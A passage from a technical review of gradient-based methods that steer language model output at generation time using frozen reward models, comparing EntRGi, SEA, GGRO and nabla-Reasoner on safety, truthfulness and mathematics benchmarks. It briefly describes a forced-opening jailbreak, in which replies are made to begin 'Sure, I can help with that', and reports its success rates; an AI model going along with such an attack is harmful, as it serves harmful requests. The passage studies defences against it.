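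Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, proved that this holds generally. On average, the straight-through gradient is a first-order approximation, which estimates the difference in score between two tokens from the slope at only one of them. Their alternative, ReinMax, averages the slopes at both. In the example, the average of −2 and +2 is zero, which is correct, but single draws vary more. At p = 0.9, ReinMax gives a slope of −0.20 when the draw is +1 and +1.80 when it is −1. Over many draws these average to zero, but they are much further apart than the straight-through values of −0.36 and +0.36. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, found the same trade-off in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it. The standard deviation of the gradient was 7.4 with ReinMax and 2.7 with the straight-through estimator. Both teams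 trained networks with discrete parts and did not steer text.

Straight-through gradients can be informative even though they are biased. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) passed them from general reward models back to the logits of Qwen and Llama models, and used them to decide how strongly each token should count in training. This beat weighting all tokens equally in all four of their settings. The result supports using the gradient as a guide to which tokens matter, but it comes from training, where each update is small and the program never has to replace a token based on the gradient alone.

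### Gumbel-softmax

Jang and colleagues proposed a blend that leans towards one randomly drawn token. The method starts from an exact way of sampling. For each token, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise −log(−log u), and adds it to the token's log-probability. Picking the token with the largest total is equivalent to sampling from the original probabilities. Gumbel-softmax replaces this final pick with a softmax at temperature τ:

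y(k) = exp((log q(k) + noise(k)) / τ) / Σ exp((log q(j) + noise(j)) / τ)

The scorer then receives the average of the embeddings weighted by y instead of q. If the tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have noise values of 0.5 and 1.2, the weight on the first token is 0.82 at τ = 1, 0.95 at τ = 0.5, and almost exactly 1 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature keeps the input close to a real token but makes the gradient noisy, while a high one does the reverse. Jang and colleagues therefore began with a high temperature and lowered it gradually. They also described a straight-through version, which scores the drawn token and uses the weighted average only to compute the gradient.

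In their two image tasks with ten-way choices, plain Gumbel-softmax had the lowest error, at 59.0 and 101.5. Its straight-through version scored 59.7 and 107.8, and the ordinary straight-through estimator scored 61.8 and 110.9. That ranking may not hold for steering, because the networks in these experiments were learning as they received the blends and could adapt to them, whereas a frozen scorer can't.

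Dou and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through estimator to guide models of DNA, proteins and molecules. They found that passing the gradient back through the generating network made it numerically unstable, because the network amplified some directions tens of thousands of times more than others. They obtained higher rewards by stopping the gradient at the network's output and correcting the logits directly.

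### Mixing soft and real tokens

EntRGi, short for "entropy-aware reward guidance", combines the soft embedding with the straight-through estimator. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) defines an error for each method. The vocabulary error is the distance from the scorer's input to the nearest real token. The approximation error is the distance from the scorer's input to the soft embedding through which the gradient passes. A soft embedding has no approximation error but usually has some vocabulary error, and the reverse is true of the straight-through estimator.

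EntRGi's input lies between the two:

e = e_soft + stop(w · (e_hard − e_soft)), with w = H(q) / log K

H(q) is the entropy of the language model's prediction at that position, −Σ q(k) · log q(k), and K is the vocabulary size. The weight w is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when every token is equally likely. When w is near 0, the soft embedding is already close to a real token, so using it introduces little error. As w approaches 1, the soft embedding becomes an average of many unrelated tokens, and EntRGi relies mostly on the sampled token.

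For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and log 2 is 0.693, so w is about 0.47. With the tokens at +1 and −1, the three methods compare as follows.

| Method and draw | Input | Score | Vocabulary error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft embedding | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Straight-through, +1 drawn | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Straight-through, −1 drawn | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
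| EntRGi, +1 drawn | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| EntRGi, −1 drawn | −0.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

When the draw is the likely token, EntRGi works as intended, and both errors are about half those of the other methods. When the draw is the unlikely token, the input is almost exactly midway between the two tokens, where this scorer is least accurate. Tejaswi and colleagues prove that EntRGi's approximation error is always below that of the straight-through estimator. For the vocabulary error they prove only an upper limit, and in the last row the error reaches that limit and is nearly five times the soft embedding's. EntRGi's average slope is still −0.288, because the slope of R is a straight-line function of e in this example, so no mixture of the two inputs can change the average.

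The weight is also much smaller with a real vocabulary. Tejaswi and colleagues give log K as about 11, so the same 0.9/0.1 split has a weight of only 0.03, and an even split between two tokens has a weight of 0.06. If a model splits its probability evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", the scorer receives almost entirely a blend of the two. The weight reaches one half only when the uncertainty equals that of an even split among about 245 tokens. This could be a serious weakness for norms such as honesty, where compliance may depend on a choice between two opposite words. The published experiments don't isolate such cases.

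### Experiments on diffusion language models

Tejaswi and colleagues tested EntRGi on diffusion language models, which start with a reply made entirely of blanks and predict token probabilities for every blank at once. At each step, the program fills in one or more blanks, typically those where the prediction is most certain, and runs the model again until none remain. These models suit gradient steering because they provide a rough draft of the whole reply to score from the first step.

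The main competing method was Anchored Posterior Sampling (APS), which Rout, Lugmayr and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling*. APS is mainly a method for restoring and editing images, and its image tokens have embeddings made only of −1s and +1s. It averages the embeddings, rounds each entry to −1 or +1, and uses the straight-through estimator to pass the gradient back. The paper also reports a very small test on language, which used 20 questions and a small general reward model. In that test, a separate judge's score for the Dream model rose 22%, from 3.75 to 4.58.

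EntRGi's evaluation was much larger. Tejaswi and colleagues tested two diffusion models, Dream with 7 billion parameters and LLaDA with 8 billion. The scorers were four Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. All four rate general quality and don't take a written norm as input. The researchers used 320 prompts from each of three collections, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which cover safety, factual accuracy, knowledge and following instructions. They repeated the runs with five random seeds. Replies were up to 128 tokens long, and the program filled in one token per step.

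Before filling in each token, the program took three gradient steps on the logits of all the remaining blanks. These steps optimize only the reward, because EntRGi has no fluency term to favor text to which the frozen model assigns high probability. The text stays close to the model's style only because there are few steps and the model predicts again after each token.

To check whether higher rewards meant better replies, the researchers had a separate judge, the 72-billion-parameter LMUnit, rate each reply from 1 to 5 on five written questions about relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and freedom from harmful content. They averaged the ratings. The table gives the results for Dream with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Each method produced four replies per prompt, and "reward" is the score of the best one.

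| Method | RewardBench 2: reward | Judge | JudgeBench: reward | Judge | RM-Bench: reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 1.65 | 3.91 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Soft embeddings | 3.95 | 4.22 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| APS | 3.62 | 4.22 | 1.87 | 3.93 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 4.25 | 2.44 | 3.98 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

EntRGi has the highest judge score on all three collections, but the margins are small. It leads best-of-4 by 0.02 to 0.10 points on the five-point scale. Its lead over plain soft embeddings is 0.01 to 0.03 points, about the size of the standard errors, and soft embeddings have a slightly higher reward on RewardBench 2. EntRGi's reported improvement of about 33% over APS in reward means little because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

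At a temperature of 0.1, best-of-4 has little to choose from because its four samples are nearly alike. On JudgeBench, its best reply had a reward of 0.00 and its average reply −0.07. This makes the gap between EntRGi and best-of-4 look much larger. On RewardBench 2, the judge's scores were 4.22 for EntRGi and 3.74 for best-of-4. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased best-of-4's score to 4.15, so 0.7 is the fairer comparison. The results at 0.1 do show a practical advantage of the mixture, because EntRGi's rewards were at or near the top at both temperatures, while APS had higher rewards than soft embeddings at 0.1 and lower ones at 0.7.

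Gradients improved the typical reply as well as the best of four, which matters to an operator who can generate only one. At 0.7, EntRGi's average reward was 2.20 on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.38 for unguided samples, and it was also higher on the other two collections. At 0.1, however, its average on RM-Bench was 2.75, below the unguided 3.02.

Results also depended on the quality of the scorer. With the smallest reward model, best-of-4 had the highest judge score on RM-Bench, at 4.01 compared with EntRGi's 3.98. With the largest, EntRGi led on all three collections. When the researchers reversed the weighting, so that uncertain positions used soft embeddings and confident ones used sampled tokens, average reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 2.20 to 1.79. This suggests that the original weighting helps. Increasing the number of gradient steps from four to five lowered the judge's score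 on RM-Bench by 0.08 to 0.10 with each of the three Qwen-based reward models.

These gains take extra computation. In a speed test on 32 prompts with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-4 produced 0.31 samples per second and EntRGi with three gradient steps produced 0.14. With one gradient step, EntRGi produced 0.29, and its best reward was slightly higher than best-of-4's (2.64 compared with 2.49). The researchers didn't test best-of-8, which would be a fairer comparison for the three-step version. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) reduces the computation needed to guide diffusion models by computing the reward gradient once and reusing it for several tokens. It ran up to 4.4 times faster than guiding one token at a time, with similar quality.

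The experiments show that using gradients from a frozen reward model during generation can modestly improve the text, as scored by a separate judge. The judge's average scores are weak evidence about any particular norm, because only one of its five questions concerns harm.

### Why the two models need the same vocabulary

A soft embedding weights row k of the scorer's embedding table by the language model's probability for token k. This works only if k stands for the same token in both models. Models with different vocabularies may also split text differently. If "deceive" is one token in one model and two in the other, the positions in the draft no longer line up. Best-of-N avoids these problems by converting the finished reply to ordinary text and tokenizing it again for the scorer, but no gradient can pass through that conversion.

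The simplest solution is to choose a language model and a scorer that share a vocabulary. Hu and colleagues scored their Qwen model with a Qwen-based reward model, and their Llama model with a Llama-based one. Dream is built on a Qwen model, so the Qwen-based Skywork models fit it. The two models' embedding tables can differ, because the program takes only the probabilities from the language model and uses the scorer's embeddings.

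Methods that adjust embeddings directly, instead of logits, need the scorer and the language model to share an embedding table. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) replaced the embedding table of RoBERTa, a model often used for classifying text, with that of GPT-2 Large, the language model to be steered, and then fine-tuned RoBERTa to work with the new embeddings. In principle this can adapt any scorer, but it takes labelled data and a training run for each new vocabulary.

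Tejaswi and colleagues took a cruder approach with LLaDA, which has its own vocabulary. Only 45% of its tokens also appear in Qwen's vocabulary, and 55% in Llama's. They gave every missing token an embedding of all zeros, so the scorer provides no information about it. The probabilities of missing tokens can still change, because the softmax redistributes whatever the other tokens gain or lose. Even so, EntRGi's best replies scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than best-of-4's across the three collections and two reward models. The reported scores come only from the reward models that guided the text, not from the separate judge, so they are weaker evidence of real improvement than the results for Dream.

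The vocabulary requirement limits which scorers an operator can use to steer a model towards a written norm. A yes-or-no judge made from an open Llama model can pass gradients to a Llama model with the same vocabulary, but steering a Qwen model towards the same norm would normally require a second judge. The second judge's verdicts might differ from the first's.

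## Optimising the logits of a whole draft at once

When a scorer can pass gradients to every position in a draft, a program can revise the whole text before finalising any of it. The end of a reply can then affect its opening, and the scorer never has to score an unfinished sentence. Unlike diffusion models, most language models generate text from left to right, so the program has to start from a draft the model has already finished.

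### From output rules to energies

Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints*, used gradients at generation time to make a network's output follow strict rules about its form. In one task, the network turned a sentence into a series of commands for building a diagram of its grammar, and some series don't build a valid diagram. The program counted the rule violations in the network's output. If it found any, it changed the network's weights slightly to make that output less likely, then ran the network again. A penalty kept the weights close to their original values, which the program restored for each new sentence. The best parser broke the rules on 187 of 2,415 test sentences, and the method repaired 175 of these. The F1 score on the 187 sentences rose from 71.5 to 77.0.

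This method changes the network's weights, though only temporarily. The gradient passes only through the network's probability for its own answer, not through the rule checker, so the checker can be any program that returns a number, and in principle even a judge that writes out a critique. But such a gradient only pushes the network away from a bad answer, without pointing to a better one. The median repair took 6 to 20 steps, depending on the network, and the slowest took more than 50.

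Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, kept the weights frozen and moved the logits. They gave each draft an energy, which is a single number that is low for good drafts and high for bad ones:

E(z) = −Σ λᵢ · fᵢ(z)

Here z stands for the logits at every position in the draft, fᵢ measures how well the draft meets one requirement, and λᵢ is the weight of that requirement. An energy E defines a distribution in which a draft's probability is proportional to exp(−E). The steered distribution p* has this form, with energy −log p(y|x) − λ·s(x,y,n).

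To sample from the distribution, they used Langevin dynamics, which repeats the following update:

z ← z − η · ∇E(z) + noise

The step size is η. The gradient moves the draft towards lower energy, and the noise stops it from settling in the nearest low point. If the steps are small and the noise is the right size, the procedure eventually visits each region about in proportion to its probability under the distribution. In the standard version, which Lin and Zhang set out in an appendix, the standard deviation of the noise is √(2η). Qin and colleagues typically lowered the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 over 2,000 steps, so their procedure starts as a mostly random search and ends as almost pure optimisation.

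One of the requirements is fluency. At each position, the frozen model predicts a distribution p for the next token, and the draft's own logits give a distribution q. The fluency term is

f = Σ p(v) · log q(v)

added up over all positions. It is highest when q equals p. It isn't the KL divergence in the steering objective, though, and the difference matters. In the three-token example from the first section, the steering formula at λ = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Maximising this fluency term plus the average score, with no noise, gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48. The optimised version puts more probability on C, the token that the frozen model is least likely to choose.

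The gap grows as C becomes less plausible. Suppose the frozen model gives C a probability of one in a billion and splits the rest two to one between A and B. The steering formula then gives C practically nothing, but the optimum under the fluency term still gives it a third. This is because the fluency term penalises a draft heavily for putting too little probability on tokens that are likely under the model, but only lightly for putting probability on unlikely ones. A senseless token with a high score can therefore keep a substantial probability.

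Even with the fluency term in place, the text could lack fluency, which Qin and colleagues attributed to competition between the requirements. They therefore added a filter to the step that converts the logits into text. At each position, the frozen model lists its k most likely tokens given the text so far, and the program picks the one with the highest optimised logit.

Their other requirements were hand-written formulas for goals such as including certain keywords or making a given next sentence likely, so the results aren't direct evidence about learned scorers. With GPT-2 XL as the frozen model, the method included 94.5% of the required keywords, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for that task. But people rated its text as less fluent than NeuroLogic's, at 2.07 out of 3 compared with 2.53. In a second task, the model had to write the missing middle sentence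 of a story. When the requirement that the story's ending follow naturally was dropped, the grammar rating rose from 4.17 to 4.61 out of 5, and the overall coherence rating fell from 2.83 to 2.77. The method was also slow for such a small model, taking 33.6 seconds per sample in one test.

### How SEA revises a draft

Simple Energy Adaptation, or SEA, applies the same idea to more recent models. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, replaced the handwritten requirements with a general reward model, which doesn't read a written norm. The procedure has six steps:

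1. The frozen model writes a reply, and the program keeps the logits for every position. In the main experiments it does this four times, which gives four starting points.
2. The program treats these logits as the numbers to adjust. The weights of both models stay fixed.
3. It passes the draft to the frozen model and the reward model, using the straight-through estimator, and computes two gradients: one for how likely the frozen model finds the draft, and one for the reward.
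4. It moves the logits along the weighted sum of the two gradients, adds random noise, and repeats steps 3 and 4.
5. It converts the logits into text, using the frozen model's k most likely tokens as a filter. A similar mask narrows the search during optimisation.
6. It gives the text back to the frozen model with a revision prompt, which asks the model to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences without changing the meaning.

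With consistent signs, the energy and the update are

E(z) = −log p(z|x) − λ · r(x,z)

z ← z − η · ∇E(z) + noise

where r is the reward. Written out, the update adds η times the gradient of log p(z|x) + λ·r(x,z), so it raises both fluency and reward. Yuan and colleagues print the energy without the minus signs but still subtract its gradient. Followed literally, their update would lower both quantities. Rewards rose in their experiments, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formulas.

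In the main experiments λ was 10, which is strong steering. Under the formula for p*, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's weight by about 22,000. However, SEA is closer to a noisy search for high-scoring drafts than to exact sampling from p*. The printed algorithm uses noise with a standard deviation of 1 whatever the step size, whereas the standard version with η = 0.1 would use about 0.45. With plain gradient steps, this extra noise would have the same effect as dividing the energy by five. The program instead uses Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each number according to its recent gradients. It also stops after a fixed number of steps, typically before it converges.

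The value of k also limits how much the reward can change the draft. Yuan and colleagues set it to 10 for the tests of safety and truthfulness, and to 1,000 for mathematics. With k = 10, the reward gradient can only shift the choice among the frozen model's ten most probable tokens at each position. This protects fluency, but the program can reach a very different reply only through a series of tokens that are each plausible under the frozen model.

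The revision prompt is there because the draft has a fixed length. The optimisation doesn't make the text end at the end of a sentence, so it may stop halfway through a thought or continue after the answer is complete. The frozen model therefore reads the optimised draft and writes the final reply as ordinary text. No gradient acts on this last step, and the program doesn't enforce the steering objective on the rewritten text.

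### Results on safety, truthfulness and mathematics

Yuan and colleagues tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, that had been trained on example replies but not on human preferences. They also tested a 1-billion-parameter Instruct model that had been trained on human preferences. The scorer was a 3-billion-parameter general reward model. To measure safety, they used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and a separate classifier to label each reply as harmful or not. To measure truthfulness, they used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and a separate judge model to rate the answers. For mathematics, they sampled 200 school problems from GSM8K and 200 harder competition problems from MATH.

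| Test and frozen model | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 1B: harmful replies | 65.96% | 43.85% | 5.58% |
| AdvBench, 3B: harmful replies | 50.77% | 28.27% | 6.92% |
| AdvBench, 8B: harmful replies | 14.42% | 8.85% | 3.85% |
| AdvBench, 1B Instruct: harmful replies | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.19% |
| TruthfulQA, 1B: truthful answers | 59% | 78% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA, 1B Instruct: truthful answers | 72% | 77% | 89% |
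| GSM8K, 1B Instruct: correct answers | 32.0% | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| MATH, 1B Instruct: correct answers | 27.5% | 16.0% | 32.0% |

SEA greatly reduces harmful replies from the 1B model. The next-best method in that test, a search that builds the reply in chunks and keeps the highest-scoring partial replies, left 24.81% of replies harmful. SEA's advantage is greatest where the frozen model seldom writes a safe reply unaided, which is also where best-of-N should be least effective. For the Instruct model, the figures amount to four harmful replies without steering and one with SEA.

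The other gains are less certain. SEA and best-of-64 score the same on TruthfulQA for the 1B model, and they differ by two problems on GSM8K. On MATH, SEA solves nine more problems out of 200 than the unsteered model.

The best-of-N results on MATH also look odd. With N = 8, the selected answers had an average reward of 4.84, compared with 6.19 for a single unsteered answer. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers can't lower the average reward if all the answers come from the same distribution. The unsteered answers probably came from different sampling settings, perhaps greedy decoding, which tends to help with mathematics. If so, the 16.0% for best-of-64 partly reflects its sampling settings, and SEA's lead over it on MATH is weak evidence that gradients help.

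SEA took about as long as best-of-N sampling. Yuan and colleagues timed the 8B model with the 3B reward model on two A100 GPUs. Best-of-64 took 7.3 seconds per reply and best-of-128 took 11.3. SEA took 9.2 seconds with four starting points and 50 steps, and 5.8 seconds with ten steps. It used more memory, 48 gigabytes per GPU compared with 28 for best-of-64. The ten-step run was almost as safe as the 50-step run. Of its 520 replies, 4.04% were harmful, compared with 3.85% for the longer run, a difference of one reply.

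### What the reward gradient contributes

Yuan and colleagues tested which parts of SEA matter by removing them one at a time, using the 1B model. Without steering, 65.96% of this model's AdvBench replies were harmful and 59% of its TruthfulQA answers were truthful.

| Version of SEA | Harmful, four starts | Harmful, one start | Truthful, four starts | Truthful, one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.58% | 13.65% | 78% | 69% |
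| No reward gradient | 19.62% | 31.15% | 70% | 72% |
| No fluency gradient | 12.69% | 25.38% | 71% | 76% |
| No added noise | 6.73% | 17.31% | 75% | 71% |
| Random starting logits | 4.04% | 11.73% | 70% | 70% |

With one starting point and no reward gradient, the share of harmful replies fell by 35 percentage points. Adding the reward gradient lowered it by another 17.5 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement from a single start comes from something other than the reward gradient. With four starts, the proportion is about three-quarters. The reward scores show the same pattern. Four starts without a reward gradient produced an average reward of −7.26 on AdvBench, close to the −7.16 of best-of-64, which uses the reward model to choose among 64 replies.

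The evidence that the reward gradient affects truthfulness is weak. Removing it lowered the number of correct answers out of 100 by eight with four starts, but raised it by three with one start. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement seen without a reward gradient to the random walk, in which noise makes the program explore many versions of the draft, much as best-of-N explores many samples. But exploration alone does not favour safe text. It would help only if the program also used the reward model to pick among the drafts. Such a step is plausible with four starts, which produce four texts when only one reply is needed. With a single start, the program would have to choose among successive versions of the same draft. The noise also can't be the main cause, because the version with no added noise still cut harmful replies to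 17.31% with a single start.

The revision prompt could also explain the drop in harmful replies, and none of these experiments rules that out. A model that rewrites a damaged draft may produce something milder than the original, particularly since one version of the prompt doesn't show it the user's request. Rewriting alone might turn a half-finished set of instructions into a general remark about the subject. A direct test would be to give the same revision prompt to the unsteered replies and count how many are still harmful. Scoring SEA's text before the revision would also help. Yuan and colleagues report neither result.

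Shorter or vaguer text could also account for some of the effect. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a way to teach people how to manipulate stock prices. The unsteered 1B model describes five methods at length, with warnings that they are illegal, while SEA's reply is two sentences calling manipulation illegal and harmful. The reward may have encouraged a real refusal, but destroying the detail in a harmful draft would also lower the harm count, because a classifier for dangerous content would not flag vague or garbled text. The results from random starting logits are consistent with this second explanation. Starting from noise instead of a real reply gave the lowest harm rate in the table, 4.04%, but with four starts it also reduced truthful answers from 78% to 70%.

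A separate experiment suggests that the quality of the scorer matters. When Yuan and colleagues switched to a reward model that ranks lower on safety in a standard benchmark, harmful replies from the 1B model rose from 5.58% to 10.58%. Both figures are well below the 19.62% without a reward gradient. The comparison does not separate the effect of the gradients from that of any selection by reward at the end.

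An agreement scorer could replace the reward model in the energy without other changes to the algorithm. If a steered reply then scored better on honesty, an operator would still need to know whether the norm's gradient had changed its claims or the rewriting had merely removed the claims that could be false.

### A rerun by a competing team

Lin and Zhang ran SEA as a baseline for their own method, GGRO, which inserts reward-guided tokens at selected points instead of adjusting every position. They paired the 8B Llama Instruct model with an 8B Skywork reward model, and the 3B Llama Instruct model with the reward model that Yuan and colleagues had used. Neither reward model takes a written norm as input.

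The safety test was the forced-opening attack from the first section, in which each reply begins "Sure, I can help with that". Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the helpfulness of replies to 150 ordinary prompts from 1 to 10. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are sets of multiple-choice questions, and MMLU-Pro is the harder of the two.

| Test | 8B: unsteered | 8B: best-of-64 | 8B: SEA | 3B: unsteered | 3B: best-of-64 | 3B: SEA |
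|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 54.0% | 34.3% | 42.2% | 67.8% | 65.9% | 64.1% |
| Helpfulness | 8.03 | 8.67 | 7.34 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 6.89 |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.0% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 52.5% | 49.9% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 30.7% |

Lin and Zhang conclude that changing the logits directly often produces incoherent text. The revision prompt can repair some of the damage, but the result depends on how well the frozen model rewrites. They say this dependence hurts the weaker 3B model most. Their results are consistent with this explanation, although they didn't measure coherence separately.

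On the 8B model, SEA reduced successful attacks by 12 percentage points and answered more questions correctly than the unsteered model on both sets. It did worse only on helpfulness. The 3B results are much worse, with a drop of nearly nine points on MMLU-Pro. The standard deviations on that test were about one point across four runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of frozen models partly explains why these results differ from the original ones. SEA's most striking improvement came from a 1B model that answered two-thirds of harmful requests harmfully and so had much room to improve. Instruct models already write good replies to ordinary prompts, so a method that alters every position can more easily make those replies worse. Best-of-64 only chooses among fluent replies without changing their wording, which may be why it beat SEA in every test on the 8B model.

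The tests also measure different things. A harm classifier can't detect awkward grammar, and a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't assess the sentences around it. SEA did well on the diversity score Yuan and colleagues reported, but that score measures how seldom short phrases repeat, and muddled text may repeat very little. A judge of overall helpfulness is more likely to notice muddle. This difference can't be the whole explanation, however, because Yuan and colleagues also tested the 8B model on HH-RLHF, the collection from which Lin and Zhang took their ordinary prompts, and SEA raised the win rate from 66.67% to 83.33%. The frozen model was again one without preference training, and the sample may have been small, because all four win rates there are multiples of one-sixtieth, which would fit as few as 60 prompts.

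The reward model probably doesn't explain the poor 3B results, because both comparisons used the same one. Model size alone doesn't explain them either, since Yuan and colleagues reported gains in mathematics with a 1B Instruct model, which should be worse at repairing text than a 3B one. SEA has several settings that its designers tuned for each task, including k and the softmax temperature for the reward model's input. A rerun can miss a good combination, although Lin and Zhang state that they searched for good settings for every method. Each team was promoting its own method and tuned the competing ones itself, so both comparisons may favour the team's own method.

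The attack results are the hardest to reconcile. Yuan and colleagues argue that SEA should resist forced openings especially well because it adjusts all positions together. In their test on 50 AdvBench requests, the 1B Instruct model with SEA gave no harmful replies at any of three lengths of harmful opening, while best-of-N grew less safe as the opening got longer. In the rerun, SEA failed on 42.2% of requests with the 8B model, more often than best-of-64. The two tests used different requests, forced openings and safety classifiers, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

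Some of SEA's published samples support the complaint about fluency. Asked what CERN did in 2012, the steered 1B Instruct model correctly says that it discovered the Higgs boson and gives the date. But it misnames CERN "the European Organization for Particle Research" and describes the particle as "predicted but the Standard Model". Yuan and colleagues present this as a richer answer than the best-of-64 reply, which is one correct and grammatical sentence.

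## Optimising the logits while the text is being written

SEA optimises every position of a draft and then has the frozen model repair it. ∇-Reasoner also optimises a draft, but keeps only one token from it and lets the frozen model write what follows, repeating this at each position in turn. Because the frozen model always continues from ordinary text, it has no damaged draft to rewrite. GGRO makes a similar change at a small number of positions. The published tests of both ∇-Reasoner and GGRO use general reward models, not written norms, to score text.

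### How ∇-Reasoner chooses a token

Wang and colleagues built ∇-Reasoner for mathematics problems. The basic version repeats five steps:

1. The frozen model writes a complete reply, and the program keeps the logits for every position.
2. The program adjusts all these logits together, taking 20 gradient steps that raise the sum of a fluency term and the reward.
3. It samples a new first token from the adjusted logits and discards the rest of the optimised draft.
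4. If the new token differs from the original, the frozen model writes a fresh continuation after it. The program keeps the new token only if the new reply has a higher reward.
5. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

Step 2 maximises

log p(y|x) + λ · r(x,y)

where r is the reward. The fluency term is the log-probability of the draft, which is stricter than the term in COLD. A token with a probability of one in a billion adds −20.7 to the total, so a score of 2 can't rescue it at λ = 1.

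Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified problem. A man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The frozen model multiplied 80,000 by 1.5, took the result as the new value, and reported a loss of $10,000. ∇-Reasoner changed the multiplication sign to a plus sign, so that the model would add the increase to the original price. The model still gave the total as $120,000, so a second revision changed "120" to "200", which led to the correct profit of $70,000.

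Step 4 guards against misleading gradients by comparing the rewards of real texts. But each comparison is noisy because the frozen model samples the new continuation at random. A token can win the comparison because the rest of the reply turned out well by chance.

### What the gradient contains

For the token at position i, the gradient has three parts:

∇ᵢ log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens) + ∇ᵢ log p(later tokens | yᵢ and earlier tokens) + λ · ∇ᵢ r(x,y)

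Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the choice of token at position i. Suppose the draft reads "The treatment is safe, so doctors avoid it." The first part depends only on "The treatment is", after which the model may well favour "safe". The second part depends on how well each candidate fits the words that follow, and "so doctors avoid it" is more likely after "unsafe". The third part is the gradient of the whole sentence's reward.

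Wang and colleagues note that earlier gradient methods often left out the second part, so a token had to fit the text before it but not the text after it. Including it should help when a later line of a calculation reveals an earlier mistake, but it could also make a mistake harder to correct. If a draft contains the false claim that a supplement works, followed by three sentences on the dose, those sentences make the claim more probable, and the reward gradient has to outweigh that effect.

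### Three ways to save computation

Without shortcuts, the program would repeat all 20 gradient steps for every token and would often need a new continuation too. Wang and colleagues say that removing any one of their three shortcuts often raises the running time to several hours per sample.

With the straight-through estimator, both models read only the top token at each position, and a small change to the logits usually leaves all the top tokens the same. When it does, the gradients with respect to those tokens also stay the same, so the program can cache and reuse them without losing accuracy. Caching avoided 63.8% of the model calls needed for gradients.

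The program also reuses continuations. The draft for the next position is the new continuation if the program accepts the new token, or the rest of the old reply if it rejects it. This saved 74.1% of the calls that generate text token by token, and it lets the program keep a good continuation found by chance. The program stops revising after a set number of continuations. The main experiments set this to eight, including the original reply, so the program tests only about seven replacement tokens per reply.

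The program skips optimisation at positions where the entropy is below 0.25 or the gradient is small. When one token has almost all the probability, the gradient for every logit is close to zero, so optimisation would change little. This avoided 89.2% of the optimisation steps.

### The link to reinforcement learning

KL-regularised reinforcement learning is fine-tuning towards the objective that the steered distribution p* maximises, so p* is its ideal result. Wang and colleagues prove that moving individual samples can produce the same distribution without changing any weights. Each sample starts as a reply from the frozen model and then follows

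dy/dt = ∇( log p(y|x) + λ · r(x,y) ) + √2 · noise

As time goes to infinity, the distribution of the samples approaches p*. The equation is the continuous-time form of the Langevin dynamics used in COLD. The proof starts from a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is the path through the space of distributions that lowers the reinforcement learning objective most steeply. It then shows that the distribution of samples governed by the equation follows the same path. The last lines of the printed proof contain sign errors, but the signs in the theorem are correct.

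The theorem assumes that the language model and the reward model extend to continuous inputs, so points between tokens also have probabilities and rewards. Real texts are isolated points in that space. In the earlier two-token example, both tokens scored 0 but the blend halfway between them scored 1. A process that samples correctly from the continuous space could therefore spend most of its time on blends, and rounding these to real tokens may not produce samples from p*.

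The algorithm also differs from the process in the theorem because it takes 20 steps and adds no noise. Without noise, the gradient leads towards a single best answer. In the three-token example at λ = 1, noise-free optimisation would eventually put all the probability on B, whereas p* gives B only 0.38. The algorithm then keeps one token and compares replies by reward alone. The theorem therefore supports the choice of objective, but it doesn't show that ∇-Reasoner's replies follow the steered distribution.

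### Results on mathematics problems

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Majority voting samples eight answers and picks the most common one.

| Frozen model and test | Single greedy answer | Best-of-8 | Majority of 8 | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 43.8 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AMC | 33.0 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 23.3 |
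| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 71.2 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 80.4 |
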